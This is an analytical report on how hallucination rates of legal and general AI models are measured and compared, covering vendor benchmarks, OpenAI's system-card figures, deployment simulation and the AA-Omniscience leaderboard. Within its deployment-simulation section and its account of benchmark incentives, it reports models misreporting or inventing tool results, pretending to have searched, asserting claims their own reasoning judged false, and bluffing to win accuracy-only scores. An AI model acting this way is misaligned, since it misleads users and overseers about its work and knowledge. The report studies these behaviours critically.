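Vals published its first legal report in February 2025, covering seven tasks, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. LexisNexis entered Lexis+ AI but withdrew it from everything except legal research, which Vals held back for a later report, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Vendors could choose which tasks to enter. Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in four of the seven and beat the human lawyers in all four, but this doesn't show how CoCounsel would have done on the other three.

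Vals AI's legal research report, *VLAIR* (2025), followed in October. It covers ChatGPT and three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Of the three large research providers, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex agreed to enter its Vincent AI but withdrew before publication, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals's terms allow any vendor to withdraw before publication. The published scores therefore come only from companies willing to have them published, and they may well be higher than a compulsory test would have produced.

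The test was otherwise careful. Law firms supplied 200 questions with model answers, and Vals later dropped one because of an error. A US firm provided lawyers to answer the same questions within two weeks, and they could use any research tool without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%.

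The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, according to a press release from Alexi, the legal products scored 78% to 81%, ChatGPT 80% and the lawyers 71%. The legal products' main advantage over ChatGPT was in their sources, where they scored six points higher on average.

Evaluators gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of answers contained a hallucination. An answer with small factual errors could still earn two points if it reached the right conclusion, though the Stanford team would have counted it as hallucinated. An average of 80% could mean that 20% of answers earned no points and the rest earned three, or that 60% earned two and the rest earned three. Some of the answers that earned two would have lost a point for an omission, which is not a hallucination.

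Omissions also lowered the lawyers' scores. They scored 18% on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations because they gave a short answer without the exceptions, while every AI product scored at least 80%. But the lawyers had fewer scores of zero, the mark for an answer that was substantively wrong or missing. A client who mainly wants to avoid false answers might reasonably prefer the lawyers, despite their lower average.

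Some of the report's figures are hard to reconcile. The AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, and Vals AI gives an average margin of 31 points where AI did better and 9 points where the lawyers did. Together these figures would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, but the published lead is between 5 and 9 points. Vals AI must have calculated the margins on some other basis, which the report does not explain.

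Alexi used these results in a press release, advertising that ChatGPT's non-response rate was four times as high as its own. The counts were eight questions out of 200 for ChatGPT and two for Alexi, and ChatGPT sometimes answered from its training data after failing to find a source. Vals discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

The Stanford figures are too old to describe current products. LLRX calls it "foolish and cringe" to cite them against vendors in 2026, since both legal and general-purpose tools have improved greatly. But complaints have continued. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) discusses alleged hallucinations from both companies' tools, including a case in which someone apparently used the tool after August 2025.

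Vals AI has kept testing AI on law in 2026, but it has mostly tested general-purpose models. On its *Immigration Bench*, which has 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law, the best model in October was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with 75.4%. The top score on its *LegalBench*, which tests legal reasoning, was 88.6%. Neither figure is a hallucination rate for a research product that searches a legal database and cites what it finds. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis sell the best-known products of that kind, and neither company's tool appears in Vals AI's report on legal research.

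## OpenAI's figures from ChatGPT conversations, from GPT-5 to GPT-6

Like companies that sell legal research tools, OpenAI knows what its users ask, while outside testers have to guess. In August 2025 it published error rates for GPT-5 on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. These were much lower than the rates for the models GPT-5 replaced. Over the next year OpenAI changed the prompts, the errors it counted and the models it compared, so its later figures are not directly comparable with the first ones.

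### How OpenAI tested GPT-5

GPT-5 combined two main models: gpt-5-main, which answers most questions quickly, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons for longer before answering harder ones. OpenAI compared each with its predecessor, gpt-5-main with GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking with o3.

All four models answered prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing available. An AI grader that could also search the web then extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. The first three columns below come from OpenAI's chart of the results, and the last is calculated from them.

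| Model | Claims with a minor or major error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

The claim-level error rate of gpt-5-thinking was 65% lower than o3's, and 78% fewer of its answers had a major error. The fast model improved less over GPT-4o, by 26% and 44% on the same measures. Part of its improvement came from making fewer claims, since its answers contained 38% fewer wrong claims but also 13% fewer correct ones.

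If errors of all kinds occurred independently, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and 70% of o3's would contain at least one. Errors tend to cluster, which would lower both figures. Even so, 4.8% probably far understates the chance that an answer contains any error.

The size of the improvement also depends on the prompts. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-5-thinking made 65% fewer errors than o3 on prompts from ChatGPT conversations. It made over 80% fewer, with or without browsing, on LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, and on FActScore, which asks for biographies. On SimpleQA's short questions, without browsing, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% wrongly and o3 answered 46% wrongly, a reduction of 13%.

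OpenAI used o3, one of the models being compared, to grade the LongFact and FActScore answers. AI graders can favour their own output, so this may have made gpt-5-thinking's lead over o3 look smaller than it was. OpenAI does not name the grader it used for ordinary conversations.

### What 75% agreement means

To check that grader, OpenAI had people judge the claims the grader had extracted. Their verdicts matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which made OpenAI confident in the results.

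Whether 75% agreement is good depends on the mix of true and false claims, which OpenAI did not publish. If the grader and the people each called 90% of claims true, they would agree on 82% by chance, so 75% would be worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.39. If each called half of the claims true, they would agree on 50% by chance, and 75% would give a respectable kappa of 0.5.

The grader called only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims false. If OpenAI had drawn the validation sample from all of gpt-5-thinking's claims, the grader and the people could have disagreed on at most 4.5% of claims because the grader alone called them false. To reach 25% disagreement, the people would have had to reject at least another 20.5% that the grader accepted. Most disagreements would then have been errors that only the people saw, which is the opposite of what OpenAI describes.

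If instead the grader flagged at least as many claims as the people did, it must have flagged at least 12.5% of the sample. In practice the share would be higher, because it could be as low as 12.5% only if the grader and the people never flagged the same claim. The sample therefore probably had a much higher share of errors than gpt-5-thinking's ordinary answers, unless the people could also answer "unsure". Either way, the 75% figure is a poor guide to how well the grader did on the newest model.

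Inspecting the disagreements helps, but it cannot reveal errors that both the grader and the people missed. The inspectors could also have been biased if they knew which verdict was the grader's, and OpenAI does not say whether they knew.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Agreement combines missed errors, which make the rate too low, with false alarms, which make it too high. The observed rate is the sum of the real errors the grader catches and its false alarms:

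observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. OpenAI did not publish the grader's sensitivity or specificity, so any values are assumptions. If sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.97, gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% becomes (0.045 − 0.03) / 0.87, or 1.7%, and o3's 12.7% becomes 11.1%. About two-thirds of the errors flagged in gpt-5-thinking's answers would then be false alarms, compared with about a fifth for o3.

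This correction raises the estimated improvement from 65% to 85%. In general, the correction makes the improvement larger if the grader is equally accurate on both models, because false alarms add a similar amount to both rates and make the relative difference look smaller. The grader's sensitivity cancels out when one rate is divided by the other. OpenAI's relative claim is therefore more reliable than the 75% agreement suggests.

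The grader may catch a smaller share of gpt-5-thinking's errors than of o3's, because a better model's remaining errors could be subtler. If the grader raised no false alarms, it would have to catch gpt-5-thinking's errors only 35% as often as o3's for gpt-5-thinking to be no more accurate than o3. A drop that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still mean that the real improvement is smaller than reported. The grader could also miss more errors if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to score well with it, since that would reward errors the grader misses. OpenAI used a sycophancy score in training, but does not say whether it also used a factuality score.

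The absolute rates are much more sensitive to grader error. If the grader's specificity were 95.5%, false alarms alone could account for all of gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% rate. If OpenAI measured a specificity of 97% on 500 claims known to be true, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0 to 3.4%.

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, does not assume that the grader is as accurate on new answers as it was in an earlier check. Researchers run the grader on every claim, have people check a random sample of the same claims, and adjust the grader's overall rate by the average difference between the two in that sample. Suppose a grader flags 4.5% of 100,000 claims. In a random sample of 2,000, it flags 90, of which 59 are false alarms, and misses 3 real errors. The sample therefore contains 34 real errors, or 1.7%,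 which is 2.8 points below the grader's rate. Subtracting 2.8 points from the overall 4.5% gives an estimate of 1.7%, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points.

Any such correction depends on how accurate the human checkers are. If OpenAI is right that its checkers missed errors the grader caught, treating their verdicts as the truth would make the corrected rate too low. An accurate correction would require experts with enough time to look things up.

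### A second set of figures for GPT-5 Thinking

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and also gave figures for older models, according to Lyubimova's article on the website Aigazine. By those figures, GPT-5 Thinking had errors in 1.1% of its claims and a major error in 7.3% of its answers. Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported these rates as 4.5% and 4.8%, respectively.

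The claim-level rate had fallen by three-quarters, while the rate of answers with a major error had risen by half. OpenAI warns in its cards that figures for older models may vary slightly from those published at launch, because it tests the latest versions, but these changes are not slight.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed what it counted. At about 7.5 claims per answer, a claim-level rate of 1.1% means roughly 8 wrong claims in every 100 answers. Nearly all of those claims would have to be major errors in separate answers for 7.3 of the 100 answers to contain a major error. In August, 100 answers contained 34 wrong claims, but only 4.8 of those answers had a major error. The December claim-level rate therefore probably leaves out minor errors. New prompts, longer answers or a new grader could also have changed both figures.

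In the December test, errors fell by 27% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Comparing GPT-5's August figure with GPT-5.2's December figure of 0.8% would instead suggest a fall of 82%. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, with errors in 1.5% of claims and 8.8% of answers, so accuracy did not improve with every release. Lyubimova's article describes a drop of roughly 30 to 40%, but its figures imply a drop of 21% to 47%, depending on which older model and which measure are used.

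### From ordinary conversations to flagged ones

In 2026 OpenAI moved to harder prompts. Its main test now uses conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. The table shows the figures OpenAI reported for each release.

| Release | Compared with | Prompts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.4 | User-flagged | Claims 23% more likely to be correct; answers contain an error 3% less often |
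| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | User-flagged | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | User-flagged | Slightly fewer errors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, updated (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | Roughly 60% lower error rates on all three |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | Substantially fewer errors |

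OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a good explanation for the gap between 23% and 3% in the first row, which is that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer. Suppose GPT-5.4 made eight claims per answer and got 10% of them wrong, independently of one another. About 57% of its answers would contain an error. If GPT-5.5 got 7.7% of its claims wrong, a rate 23% lower, but made about ten claims per answer, about 55% of its answers would contain an error, only 3% fewer. A user would then get two more correct claims per answer and about the same number of wrong ones, which is an improvement unless the user wants an answer free of errors.

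The phrase "23% more likely to be factually correct" is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that GPT-5.4 got at least 19% of its claims wrong, because otherwise GPT-5.5 would have to be right more than 100% of the time. An error rate that high is possible in conversations chosen for their errors. OpenAI may instead have meant that 23% fewer claims were wrong, as in the example above.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the launch post for ChatGPT's new default model, gives much larger reductions, of 52.5% and 37.3%. OpenAI compared a different pair of models, so these figures do not contradict those for GPT-5.5. The post gives no underlying rates, so a 52.5% reduction could be from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, a difference that would matter to a patient or a client. If OpenAI counted wrong claims per answer instead of the share of claims that were wrong, some of the reduction could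 come from the "tighter" answers the post advertises.

An example in the same post shows how hard it can be to score an answer. A user asks whether some incorrect algebra is right. Both models first answer that it is, then find that the solution fails. GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly concludes that there is no solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant finds the mistake and solves the equation. OpenAI reasonably calls the second answer stronger, but a rate that counts answers with at least one error would count both, because each contains a false statement.

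OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports only slightly fewer errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. A month later, in August, OpenAI reported error rates about 60% lower for an updated GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant, the model the update replaced in ChatGPT. If the older models weren't named, a reader might think that GPT-5.6 had improved greatly in four weeks.

The August test brought back prompts from more ordinary use. The primary set represents ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts, and another contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI reported the share of answers with any factual error, whereas in 2025 it had counted only major errors. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets, so reporting only the best result could have made its improvement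 look twice as large. OpenAI warned that none of these rates reflects how often errors occur in production traffic.

OpenAI repeated the warning for GPT-6 Astra, adding that it expects error rates on flagged conversations to be much higher than the true rates in production. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both from October 2026, still list the test on flagged conversations in their contents. The launch post *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* has a separate section on factuality, but *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the post for the models that followed, does not.

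### How flagged conversations can flatter a new model

Prompts that an old model failed are useful for finding improvement, but they bias a comparison against that model. Suppose two models each answer 10% of ordinary prompts wrongly. For each model, half of the errors come from prompts it always gets wrong and half are random, and the two models' consistent failures are unrelated.

Suppose testers now collect the prompts that the older model got wrong and ask both models again. The older model fails on about 53% of them, made up of the half that it always gets wrong and about 5% of the rest. The newer model fails on 10%, as it does on any set of prompts. It appears to make 81% fewer errors, although the two models are equally accurate overall. If the testers reused the older model's original answers instead of asking it again, its error rate would be 100%, and the newer model would appear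 to make 90% fewer errors.

Models from the same company probably share many weaknesses, which would make the effect smaller. OpenAI also appears to rerun the older models, since it states in its cards that comparison values come from recent versions, but it does not confirm this for the flagged conversations.

The comparison also depends on which models made the errors that users flagged, and OpenAI identifies them only as "prior models". GPT-5.4 had been out for about seven weeks when OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 results, so many of the flagged answers may have come from models older than GPT-5.4. If so, the comparison between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would be reasonably fair, because OpenAI would not have chosen the prompts based on either model's errors.

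The cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra also report how often a model repeats the exact error that the user had flagged. The problem affects this measure more, because a new model can avoid the old mistake and make a different one. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but its overall error rate, which matters more to users, was only slightly lower. Either new errors replaced many of the old ones, or the flagged errors were a small share of the total.

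Flagged conversations also leave out mistakes that users did not notice. A wrong date in a topic the user knows well is more likely to end up in the test than an invented side effect of an unfamiliar drug. A model that made fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second could still get a better score.

### The GPT-6 Astra figure that changed twice

OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports hallucination scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". As far as its description shows, the benchmark uses neither ordinary nor flagged conversations.

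Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, tracked these figures through archived copies of the post. The first copies showed 4.2% and 12.2%. About three hours after the first copy, the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening the original figures had been restored. The brief revision raised Astra's advantage from 66% fewer hallucinations to 79% fewer.

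An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The spokesperson also said the company had made changes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate. That is plausible, but a variation of a few points is large for a rate of 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card does not give the number of test items. With 500 items, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 1.8 points either way. With 5,000, it would be about 0.6 points, and a change from 4.2% to 2% would need another explanation.

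The benchmark may measure how often the model misrepresents its own abilities, rather than how often it makes factual errors. It appears in the post's table of alignment results, among tests of whether the model stays within its limits. The post also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", in which Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent what it could do. That is close to the ratio between the benchmark's two figures, 12.2% and 4.2%. If this is the same test, a "hallucination" here is something like claiming access to a tool that the model lacks, and the 4.2% is not comparable with GPT-5's 4.5%.

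OpenAI also notes that the scores in the post are the maximum across levels of reasoning effort, and that they may differ slightly from what ChatGPT produces. Reporting the best of several settings is common for tests of ability but less suitable for an error rate, since most users will not be on that setting.

### Forecasting errors from real conversations

OpenAI has a method that could estimate a model's error rate in ordinary use before release, though it has mainly applied the method to other kinds of misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method, called deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders label the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour,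 and the share of replies with each label is the forecast. After the release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

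For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026. These came after the release, but they were still blind to the outcome because no one on the team looked at the real results until the next day.

The study mainly compares its simulation with "challenging prompts", on which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts resemble the flagged conversations in OpenAI's factuality tests, since both consist of past failures. The simulation correctly predicted whether the real rate of a misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where that rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on the challenging prompts were right in 7 (54%), which is close to chance.

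This is some evidence that past failures are a poor guide to ordinary use, but it is weaker than the percentages make it look. The 13 cases come from three releases, two of which the researchers studied in retrospect, and all 13 concern disallowed content such as hate speech. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were about extremist content, where no model had produced anything unsafe, so the prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 for the challenging prompts. Over all 27 changes, large and small, it is 20 against 16.

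The simulation was also compared with the simpler assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. It did well where behaviour had changed a lot. For example, it forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport or invent the results of its tools in 198 of every 100,000 replies, up from 65 for GPT-5.2, and the actual figure was 207.

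The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product rather than to changes in what users asked, and say they have since fixed the difference they suspect was most to blame.

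In many categories, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. If factual error rates vary in the same way, a rate measured on one month's prompts could differ from the next month's even when the model is the same.

### The "fabricated facts" grader

None of the 20 categories covers ordinary factual errors. The closest, "fabricated facts", covers replies in which a model presents a claim as true after indicating in its private reasoning that the claim is false. Most hallucinations would not qualify, because the model's reasoning usually contains no such indication.

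Williams and colleagues used the simulation to forecast 127.2 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, far below the actual rate of 322.3. GPT-5.2's rate of 267.7 would have been a much more accurate forecast. The researchers had mistakenly registered that rate as 74, which made their forecast look better by comparison, and they corrected the error after seeing the results.

Even the real figure, about 0.3% of replies, could be mostly false alarms. A grader with 99.8% specificity would wrongly flag about 200 of every 100,000 honest replies, well over half of the total flagged for GPT-5.4.

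OpenAI has acknowledged problems with this grader in two system cards. Its simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from conversations was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other. In the GPT-5.6 card, it cited the grader's known low precision (many of its flags are wrong) as one reason not to worry about a forecast increase. Both cautions are sensible, but they would apply equally to a forecast decrease, and a company has less reason to look for false alarms when the results are good.

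By then OpenAI had also changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against results after release. It said it would make such checks a priority for future cards. Until it publishes one, the evidence of how well the method works comes from the GPT-5.4 study and two retrospective ones.

Outsiders can try a rougher version of the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues used it, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. An independent group could run current models on such prompts and have experts check the answers for factual errors. The existing public evidence is older. In AuthenHallu, a dataset of real conversations, 31.4% of answers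 contained errors, but those answers came from earlier models, so the figure cannot show how often ChatGPT is wrong today.

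## Two public leaderboards with different definitions of a hallucination rate

OpenAI chose both the prompts and the grader for its own figures. Public leaderboards are more even-handed, because one tester puts the same questions to every company's models. AA-Omniscience and the Hallucination Leaderboard both publish a "hallucination rate" for each model. The first, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests what models know. The second, run by Vectara, which sells software that answers questions from a customer's documents, tests whether models summarise a document without adding to it.

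### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, discarded ambiguous ones and kept those that only an expert should be able to answer. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as 24.8 for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton.

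Models take the test closed-book, without web search or documents. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. An AI grader then sorts the answers into four classes. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model would need to look up the figure counts as not attempted.

Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from these classes. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. The third figure is the hallucination rate:

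hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

This formula gives the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it leaves out correct answers.

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Its hallucination rate would have been 0%, the best possible.

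The first grader was a Google model, which Artificial Analysis chose because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. Jackson and colleagues publish the grader's instructions but not the agreement rate. The instructions contain some odd rulings. If the correct software version is "1.5.0", the answer "1.5" is incorrect and so counts as a hallucination, but 1.75 metres is a correct answer for the height of a man who is 1.73 metres tall. Such cases hardly matter for a model that gets a quarter of the questions wrong, but they could matter for one that gets 2% wrong.

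### Three rates from one run

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model answered 46.9% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, abstained on 26.6% and got 26.5% wrong. Anthropic treats the 26.5% as the most direct measure of factual hallucination. Artificial Analysis's formula gives 26.5 / (26.5 + 26.6), or 49.9%. A third tester might count only the questions Sonnet 5 attempted, which gives 26.5 / (46.9 + 26.5), or 36.1%.

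Anthropic's card also has results for other Claude models. The last column below gives their rates under the leaderboard's formula, and the rounded figures are calculated from the net scores.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 73.4% | 5.7% | 20.9% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | 21% | 21.2% | 51% |
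| Claude Mythos Preview | 72% | 7% | 21.7% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 26.5% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 18% | 30.3% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 16% | 35.0% | 69% |

Mythos 5 gave the most right answers and the fewest wrong ones, yet it has the worst rate in the last column. Sonnet 5 has the best rate, though it gave the fewest right answers and about a quarter more wrong ones than Mythos 5. The figures come from Anthropic's own runs, which used three grades instead of four and covered 41 topics instead of 42, so they may differ slightly from the leaderboard's figures.

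The ranking reverses because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left in the denominator. Suppose Sonnet 5 correctly answered half of the questions it had declined, and nothing else changed. Its hallucination rate would rise from 49.9% to 66.6%, although it would be more useful and make no more mistakes. If it instead declined questions it now answers correctly, amounting to 10% of the full set, its rate would fall to 42%.

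Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 5's score may partly reflect a fault in training rather than a lasting change in how well the model judges its own knowledge. The company had flagged the second half of the model's training run as unhealthy.

### Accurate models with high rates

By late 2026 the best models answered far more of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first at maximum reasoning effort, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12% wrong, out of the 21% it did not answer correctly, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%.

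Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). Carbon therefore gets at most 2.3% of all questions wrong. If it answers exactly 45% correctly, it gets 450 of 1,000 questions right and 23 wrong, while Fable 5.2 gets 790 right and 120 wrong.

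Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.2 gives 340 more right answers than Carbon and 97 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 3.5 times the benefit of a right one. If Carbon's accuracy is above 45%, that break-even point is lower. Someone checking drug doses might well prefer Carbon, while someone looking for leads to verify might prefer Fable 5.2.

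Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). How often the model is wrong also depends on how many questions it answers correctly. If it answers 75% of the questions correctly, it gets about 15% wrong, and if it answers 50% correctly, it gets about 30% wrong.

Voss's article says Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time" and treats the figure as a minimum error rate for products in use. Both claims are mistaken. The 4.2% is a share of only the questions that Carbon did not answer correctly, and a product that can search the web may do better or worse than a model working from memory.

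Google's models used to have some of the highest rates. In early 2026 two of them were at 88% and 85%, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported 91% for another and said the model would almost always bluff when it did not know something, despite scoring high on accuracy. A fall from around 90% to 4% means the newer models nearly always decline or give a partial answer where the older ones would have guessed.

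Very small models can also get low rates. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost every question. LFM3-1.7B is third on the current version with 8%.

The formula can even penalise a model for answering more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, in which AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, has a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to its index score. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57% to 60%, which would subtract 0.14 points, so its index score would fall by 0.04 points overall. The net score does not have this flaw,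 since a correct answer always raises it.

### Why accuracy-only scores reward guessing

Artificial Analysis penalises wrong answers partly because of an argument in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which has two steps.

The first step explains why models make false statements at all. In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, and some facts follow no pattern. For example, a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the paper's theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the training data contain no errors. The researchers asked three popular models for the title of co-author Adam Kalai's dissertation, and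 none gave the right title or year.

The second step explains why later training has not solved the problem. Developers could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who want good benchmark results tend to produce models that guess, as students do on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

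OpenAI's blog post announcing the paper illustrates this with results from SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions on ten topics. The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% to 22%), but it got 75% of the questions wrong, compared with 26% for the newer model. Artificial Analysis's formula would give o4-mini a hallucination rate of 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini a rate of 33%. Even a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would give gpt-5-thinking-mini the higher score.

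SimpleQA does have a measure that gives some credit for abstaining. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The newer model scores higher on this measure, with about 30% against 24%. But people often quote only the first share. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*, for example, collects published results for a dozen or so models and lists only the percentage correct.

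### Scoring by a confidence threshold

OpenAI proposes that benchmarks state a confidence threshold in each question's instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% sure. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

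This penalty makes honesty the best strategy. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model gains by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and loses when its confidence is below it.

AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. The instructions require models to admit when they do not know the answer, but give no confidence threshold. A model with 60% confidence would maximise its expected score by answering, but would decline if it interpreted the instructions cautiously. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to half a point, which would lower the threshold to one in three.

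OpenAI thinks that adding more hallucination tests will not be enough, because developers will keep optimising for the dominant benchmarks, so it wants to change how those benchmarks are scored. AA-Omniscience is an additional hallucination test, but since January 2026 it has also counted towards Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which developers do care about. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports the change and discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded the article's publisher, DeepLearning.AI, has invested in Artificial Analysis.

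### Objections to the argument

One objection is that models guess even when a test discourages it. The AA-Omniscience prompt told every model that abstaining was better than being wrong, yet Artificial Analysis (2025) reported at launch that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. This weakens the case for fixing hallucinations with a better prompt more than it weakens OpenAI's argument, which is about how scoring shapes training over months or years.

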